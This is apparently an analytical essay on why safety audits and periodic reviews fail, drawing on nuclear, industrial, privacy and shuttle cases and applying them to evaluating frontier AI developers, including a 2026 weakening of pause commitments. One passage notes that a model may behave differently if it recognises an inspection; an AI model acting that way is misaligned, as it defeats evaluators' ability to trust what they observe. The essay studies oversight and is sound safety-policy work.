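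The operator and the regulator first agree on the scope and on which modern standards to use. The operator then reviews the 14 topics in the agency's 2013 guide. Some concern the plant itself, such as its design, its ageing and the condition of its equipment. Others include the calculations behind the safety case, hazards such as floods and earthquakes, lessons from other plants, staffing and emergency plans. For each topic, the operator lists where the plant falls short of current standards and knowledge. It then considers all the shortfalls together, because several small ones might add up to a serious weakness, and proposes a schedule of improvements. The regulator decides whether this is enough for the plant to keep running.

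This kind of review can reveal a safety assumption that was false from the start, or one that new research has overturned, even if nothing at the plant has changed. Suppose engineers in 1975 designed a sea wall for the worst flood in a century of records. An ordinary inspector would check the wall for cracks. Reviewers doing the ten-yearly review should also ask whether a century of records was long enough and how the sea level has changed since.

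In France, a scheduled review led to a physical change at a nuclear plant. After the third ten-yearly review of the first reactor at Fessenheim, then the country's oldest nuclear plant, the regulator ruled in 2011 that the reactor could continue only if its operator, EDF, thickened the concrete base beneath it. EDF finished the work in 2013. The regulator wanted the base to hold back a molten core for longer than the original designers had provided for, although the concrete had not deteriorated. The ruling came four months after the Fukushima accident, so the scheduled review may not have been the only reason for it.

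In 2021 the French regulator set conditions for running the 32 oldest remaining reactors beyond 40 years. EDF had to bring them closer to the safety level of its newest design, again including better protection in case the core melts. These cases show a change in behaviour, since operators did expensive building work that they might not otherwise have done. They can't show whether that work prevented harm, because severe nuclear accidents are too rare. Comparing countries wouldn't settle the question either. The United States has long relied on continuous oversight and licence renewals instead of a ten-yearly review, but its reactors and regulators differ from Europe's in many other ways.

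Ten-yearly reviews are also slow. By the detection-delay formula, even a perfect one would find faults after five years on average, and building work can delay the fix by several more. Nuclear operators can accept this because they don't depend on the review to find urgent problems. They test pumps and valves every few weeks or months, and regulators inspect plants throughout the year. The ten-yearly review is for assumptions that people rarely have a reason to question between reviews.

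### What carries over to AI

| Evidence | What it measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Harm prevented | 9.5% fewer injuries | Matched comparison group |
| The federal trial (Arnold Ventures) | Harm prevented | 3% fewer serious injuries | Just short of significance |
| Duflo and colleagues | Problems found; pollution | False passes down by about 80%; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | Can't separate the parts of the reform |
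| Barnett and colleagues | Harm prevented | Deaths of 7.03% against 7.21% | Unclear what staff did differently |
| Ehlers and colleagues | Problems found | No significant difference | Results had no consequences |
| *Null Compliance* | Audits published | 18 of 391 employers | Unknown how many owed one |
| State Comptroller (DLA Piper) | Problems found | At least 17 against the city's 1 | Potential problems, not proven ones |

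The lesson from Gujarat about who pays the auditor probably applies best to AI, because it depends on incentives. AI developers choose their outside evaluators, and will hire their own auditors under the Illinois law. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even on a fixed fee. A state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

AI auditing could not copy the Gujarat experiment exactly. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same readings, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and those few need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where getting to know the client is costly.

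Back-checks should also work in AI development, at least for claims that a second team can measure again. The second team could send a fresh set of dangerous requests to a filter, or try to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed machine, and compare its results with the first team's. Back-checks work less well for a conclusion such as "the risk of sabotage is very low". A particle reading has a right answer, within instrument error, and a legal limit to compare it with. Two honest teams of AI evaluators could disagree because one was better at drawing out what the model can do, and they would have no agreed standard for deciding which was right.

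The hospital results suggest that an AI company might also be safer while evaluators are present, whatever they find. If so, evaluators who stay for a year might do more good than those who visit for a week, although staff could get used to them. Evaluators should also be wary of taking what they see as typical, because staff may behave differently during an inspection, and so may the model if it recognises one.

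Of the methods used in other fields, measuring harm prevented is the hardest to apply to AI. The federal trial covered 13,251 workplaces where injuries happened regularly, and that was still not quite enough to confirm a 3% effect. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the harms that most concern them have happened rarely or never, so nobody could run a similar trial on AI catastrophes. Researchers will have to use indirect measures, such as how many planted faults a review finds, how quickly staff fix them and how often a back-check contradicts the original result.

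Workplace inspectors also have the advantage that many hazards stay the same. An unguarded saw injures people in the same way every year, so a checklist based on past accidents remains useful. A checklist for AI systems becomes outdated much faster, so the nuclear practice of re-examining the standard itself is attractive. The interval would have to be far shorter than ten years, because even at the slower of AISI's two estimates, the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete would double fifteen times in that period. A developer could keep its quarterly checks against the existing safety case and, perhaps once a year, have a different team judge whether it would accept that safety case if it were first submitted today.

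## Why do reviews miss problems that were there to be found?

Accident investigators often find that somebody had already reviewed the faulty equipment or the rules for using it. Some of those reviewers missed the fault because they were careless or in a hurry. Others did the review they had agreed to do, but it could not have exposed the fault, or it did expose the fault and nobody acted.

### Checking that a procedure exists

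On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank had a gauge that showed staff the fuel level, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow when the tank was too full. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. The switch didn't work because nobody at the site knew it needed a padlock to hold a lever in position.

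The operators had held audits, but the British safety regulator found that "the audits did not test the quality of the systems" or check whether people used them (Allford, *The process safety audit*). An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that the tank had a gauge and a switch, but to find the fault, someone had to simulate a full tank and see whether the flow stopped.

An independent panel reached a similar conclusion about BP after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in the same year. BP's audits had mainly checked that the legally required management systems were in place, and apparently hadn't checked whether those systems made the refinery safer. Allford thinks this is common, and that companies tend to check whether a site does what they say it does, not whether it does what it should.

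Documents are quick to check and easy to compare between sites, but they may have little to do with how people work. Bjelle and Sydnes, in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, found that companies in their Norwegian case study managed safety mostly through operating experience, with little paperwork, while the auditors concentrated on formal documents. An auditor who does this could approve a dangerous practice because it is documented, as well as criticise a safe one for lacking paperwork.

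In *Audit masquerade*, the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied the corrective actions that audits produce, which should deal with serious hazards if auditors are finding them. Bateman, introducing the research in the magazine *Safeguard*, reports that it found audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that come before a disaster, and mostly provided comfort. A list of trivial corrections doesn't prove that an auditor missed anything, because the site may have had only trivial problems. Hutchinson, speaking on the podcast The Safety of Work, called audits "very socio-political" because the people involved have conflicting interests.

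For an AI developer, the equivalent of testing the switch is sending a filter requests it should block. The yearly outside check of Anthropic's policy covers only procedures and doesn't require this kind of test.

### A result that could not change anyone's mind

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term *probative blindness* for checks that give people more confidence than the evidence justifies. The term applies when a specific safety activity is expected to provide new information but doesn't change what the decision makers believe. It therefore excludes reviews that nobody held and warnings that managers believed but ignored.

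Passing a check is weak evidence of safety if unsafe systems pass it almost as often as safe ones. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a system is safe. If a test passes 99% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, then by Bayes' theorem a pass should raise the manager's confidence to about 98%. If the test instead passes 98% of unsafe systems, a pass should raise it only to 90.1%, though the manager sees a pass in both cases.

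GS Yuasa, which made the batteries for the Boeing 787, scanned every battery for stray particles and wrinkles inside the cells, and its inspections rejected fewer than 1%. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show these defects.

People can also dismiss a correct warning because they think the check is at fault. In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well was holding back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, which should have stayed low if the cement was sound, but it rose in each of the first three tests. The crew decided that a "bladder effect" was squeezing the pipe, repeated the test on a different pipe and accepted that result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, killing 11 people.

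Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating a test until it gives a favourable result. A bad cement seal with a 30% chance of passing one test has a 76% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. An AI developer could make the same mistake by looking for bugs in a dangerous-capability test only when the model scores alarmingly high. The developer should look just as hard when the model scores low.

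Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage probative blindness:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- Their aim shifts from safety to compliance.
- They count a review as successful if it finds no problems.
- Managers want certainty and closure.
- The reviewers lack the skills or information they need.
- The reviewers work apart from the people who design or run the system.
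- It would be expensive or embarrassing to respond to a problem.

These are cautious hypotheses, drawn from four large public failures without comparing reviews that worked. A review team can still use the idea now by writing down, before it starts, which results would change the decision. If nobody can name one, the review is weak evidence.

### Reviewers who depend on the company

In 2012, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their privacy. Under the settlement, an independent professional had to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the assessments.

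Around 2014, a personality-quiz app collected data about its users and their Facebook friends. Its developer passed data on to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook had learned of the transfer by December 2015, and later estimated that it might have affected up to 87 million people. Yet PwC's assessment of the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

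PwC had assessed the privacy programme as Facebook's managers described it. An assessor who starts there can miss whatever the managers leave out, or whatever they regard as somebody else's breach. The favourable opinion doesn't show whether PwC was lenient or uninformed. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the rules for Facebook's assessors. They now had to gather facts and test samples themselves rather than rely primarily on what managers told them. The FTC also gained the power to remove an assessor.

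The Gujarat auditors depended on their clients for money, and their reports became more truthful when factories no longer chose and paid them. A reviewer with no financial interest can still depend on the company for information, which is the problem the FTC's new rules mostly addressed. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March 2026, it could not have taken the January 2026 break-in into account, because Anthropic didn't know about it either.

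Reviewers in a chain can also come to rely on the ones before them. GS Yuasa had documented one test in which it drove a nail through a battery cell, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. It had used a development version of the battery and had not tested it at its maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. Rae and Alexander describe this as an inverted pyramid. The conclusion looked well supported because four organisations had accepted it, but the later reviews had added hardly any evidence about whether a fire would spread.

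### A scope that leaves out the failed assumption

In February 2009, the Australian government announced that it would pay for insulation in private homes. Many inexperienced workers joined the industry. Between October 2009 and February 2010, four young installers died, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples to fasten foil insulation.

The programme's auditors were mainly looking for fraud. Until October 2009, they inspected fewer than 1% of installations and mostly checked paperwork. A new auditor then carried out more technical inspections, but still to check whether claims were honest and homes were eligible. Inspecting every home this way would have caught more fraud, but it would have been a poor way to find untrained workers using staple guns.

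At a meeting in February 2009, industry representatives told officials about deaths involving foil insulation in New Zealand. Early worries about fraud had also included incompetent installers and bad workmanship, but by the time auditors started work, "fraud" meant only financial fraud. After a series of risk workshops, the final risk register left out training and workplace safety. Officials assumed that Australia's state governments would enforce safety rules, and didn't check whether this was reasonable.

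The scope also became outdated. Officials first expected a few large contractors to train and manage the installers. In April 2009, they decided to let householders hire small firms instead, but they didn't update the risk register.

Anthropic's July 2026 search had a similar limit. It covered only cyber tests, so it missed the false police tip. Reviewers can't examine everything, but they can list what they have left out and name who is responsible for checking it. In the Australian case, the list would have named the states as the ones checking electrical safety, and someone could have phoned them to ask whether they were.

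### Findings that nobody acts on

HSM's *Why safety audits fail* describes audit reports that list recommended actions but leave the columns for the person responsible, the deadline and the sign-off empty. The auditors' work ends when they deliver the report, and the managers who have to fix the problems have other work to do. If nothing bad happens before the next audit, the unfixed problem may start to look tolerable.

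This happened on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. An audit in 1983 criticised the crew's practice of switching the fire pumps to manual control when divers were in the water. Five years later, the platform exploded while the pumps were on manual. The staff couldn't reach the controls to start them, and 167 people died.

HSM's other example is less convincing. A train crash in New Jersey in September 2016 killed one person and injured 114 others. A federal audit had earlier called for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on board, and the railway had not provided them. But emergency tools would not have prevented the crash.

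Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for passages in which investigators described what an audit could have done but didn't. They found nine kinds of failure and put them into four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- Audits did too little to prompt timely action on known problems that were getting worse.
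- People were confused about an audit's purpose and scope, so they didn't manage the problems effectively.
- Auditors neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork, or missed a threat while praising the site's performance.

The list covers more than inaction. Its last group resembles Buncefield and includes what Hutchinson and colleagues call "failing silently", when auditors miss a threat and praise the site anyway. This could leave managers more confident than they would have been without an audit.

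One objection is that accident investigators see only the audits that failed to prevent an accident, so superficial audits may look more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 sites are heading for an accident. At 900 of them, thorough audits prevent nine accidents out of ten, and at the other 100, superficial audits prevent only one in ten. This leaves 90 accidents in each group. Investigators would find that half of the accidents followed a superficial audit, although only a tenth of the audits were superficial.

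Hindsight adds another bias. *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) cites the argument that the conditions investigators find before disasters exist in most organisations, including successful ones. A reviewer who sees fifty minor problems doesn't know which one an investigator will later call an obvious warning. People in the industry disagree about whether a major accident means the audit before it failed. In a survey described in Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety*, about 30% of respondents agreed that it did.

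The objection is strong against claims about how often audits fail or which failure is most common. It also means the 44 reports can't show whether a focus on paperwork makes accidents more likely, because the audits that prevented accidents may have involved just as much paperwork. The objection is much weaker against the claim that audits can fail in these ways. Some evidence also doesn't start from an accident. The researchers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements at ordinary factories, and New York's Comptroller rechecked 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. Both found that the first reviewers had missed a lot. *Audit masquerade* also starts from audits rather than accidents.

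### Changing the standard instead of the practice

When a review finds that practice doesn't match the standard, the organisation can change either one to make them match. NASA originally required that no debris come off the space shuttle's external fuel tank, but a lot came off on the first flight. In 1983, a large piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's heat shield, and the review before the next flight covered the repairs but not the future risk. In 1992, foam caused the largest area of tile damage up to then, and NASA recorded it as an "accepted risk".

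By late 2002, NASA engineers were calculating a 99% chance that no foam would come off a particular area. They had left out several known losses and assumed that no foam was lost on flights without a record. Investigators later put the chance of a loss at about 10%, ten times NASA's figure. On the next mission, in early 2003, foam from that area damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. NASA had held every scheduled review, and each had made the next one easier to pass. Vaughan had described this process as the normalisation of deviance, and it happened again 17 years after Challenger.

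Critics say something similar is happening to AI developers' safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and based on seven experts' judgements of nine companies, concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They advised Anthropic to reverse its February change and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that these voluntary rules were weakening before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

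Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies were now planning to release systems even if this was "demonstrably unsafe". That claim is stronger than Anthropic's policy supports. The policy makes a pause less certain, but the company still has to describe the risk and explain in public why it thinks the benefits justify it. The panel's grades are also matters of opinion, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk. But it is undisputed that Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause in circumstances where the current one doesn't.

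The lead writer of Anthropic's third policy defended the change in February, speaking for himself and not the company. He had argued for it for about a year because he thought the old rules were distorting the company's safety work in several ways, and he didn't see it as a reluctant retreat.

The first was that the next required safeguards were out of reach. People at Anthropic understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models reached the next capability levels, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection so soon without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. An earlier target, making it very hard to trick models into helping with certain weapons, had been ambitious but achievable, and he thought it had driven real improvements. The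 new targets mostly left staff choosing between projects that would probably fail and ordinary incremental work.

The old rules also led people to put their effort into whatever the rules specified. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to prevent the theft of its models, and he worried that it had neglected less glamorous security work that would help against many threats.

His most important argument is about pressure on the reviews themselves. If Anthropic's assessors found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down alone, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

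He also doubted that a company could tell when to pause. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that pausing during this uncertainty would look like a false alarm while competitors carried on.

Rae and Alexander's work supports his point about pressure. The last of their seven conditions is that people find less when it is hard to respond to what they find, and a rule that could halt the company's main business is an extreme case. Removing the consequence is one remedy, but Anthropic could also have given the decision about thresholds to people a halt would not hurt. The current policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, and its lead author concedes that the requirement should ideally start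 at a lower level of capability. He kept the level high because outside review was still experimental and the company had little experience of it.

### Telling learning from lowering

A rule against ever loosening a standard would keep bad standards in place. Anthropic may well have been right in 2024 to extend the interval between tests from three months to six. Some questions can help an outsider decide whether an organisation has learned something or has just made its standard easier to meet:

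| Question | Shuttle foam | Anthropic's testing interval, 2024 | Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had people learned? | Earlier shuttles had landed safely | Rushed tests were less thorough, though Anthropic gave no figures | The safeguards were out of reach, and the rule put pressure on assessors |
| When did they change the standard? | After flights had broken it | After missing a deadline by three days | Before declaring a model over the line, but with a crossing expected soon |
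| What would still stop the work? | Proof that a strike was dangerous | A model without the required safeguards, as before | Failing to match rivals' safeguards, or a clear lead over them, in certain situations |
| Did the organisation add other protection? | Repairs after each flight | A promise of more thorough tests | Risk reports, published goals and some outside review |

The first question matters most. New evidence that a danger is smaller than people thought is a good reason to relax a standard. Evidence that the standard is burdensome may be a good reason to give it up, but it doesn't make the system safer. NASA had mainly learned that foam had not yet destroyed a shuttle. Anthropic's lead author argued mostly from the old rule's burden and side effects, and didn't cite new evidence that the risk was lower.

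By this test, Anthropic lowered its standard for when it must pause, whether or not it was right to do so. It may also have learned something about how to get honest assessments. If the threat of a pause was distorting the assessments, Anthropic's staff should now be more willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold. If they still hesitate at each threshold, or keep redefining it as models approach it, the old rule was probably not the main problem.

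An organisation that changes a standard can make this much easier to judge by reporting its results under both versions for a while. Anthropic could state whether its models cross the threshold for automated research as worded in February 2026, and whether they cross it as worded in July. If they cross it only under the older wording, readers will know that the new wording changed the result.

A change of standard also affects people outside the company. A government official might have decided that new laws could wait because Anthropic would stop at a dangerous level. That safety assumption became false in February 2026. Anthropic announced the change, but the official would still have to notice it and reconsider the decision.
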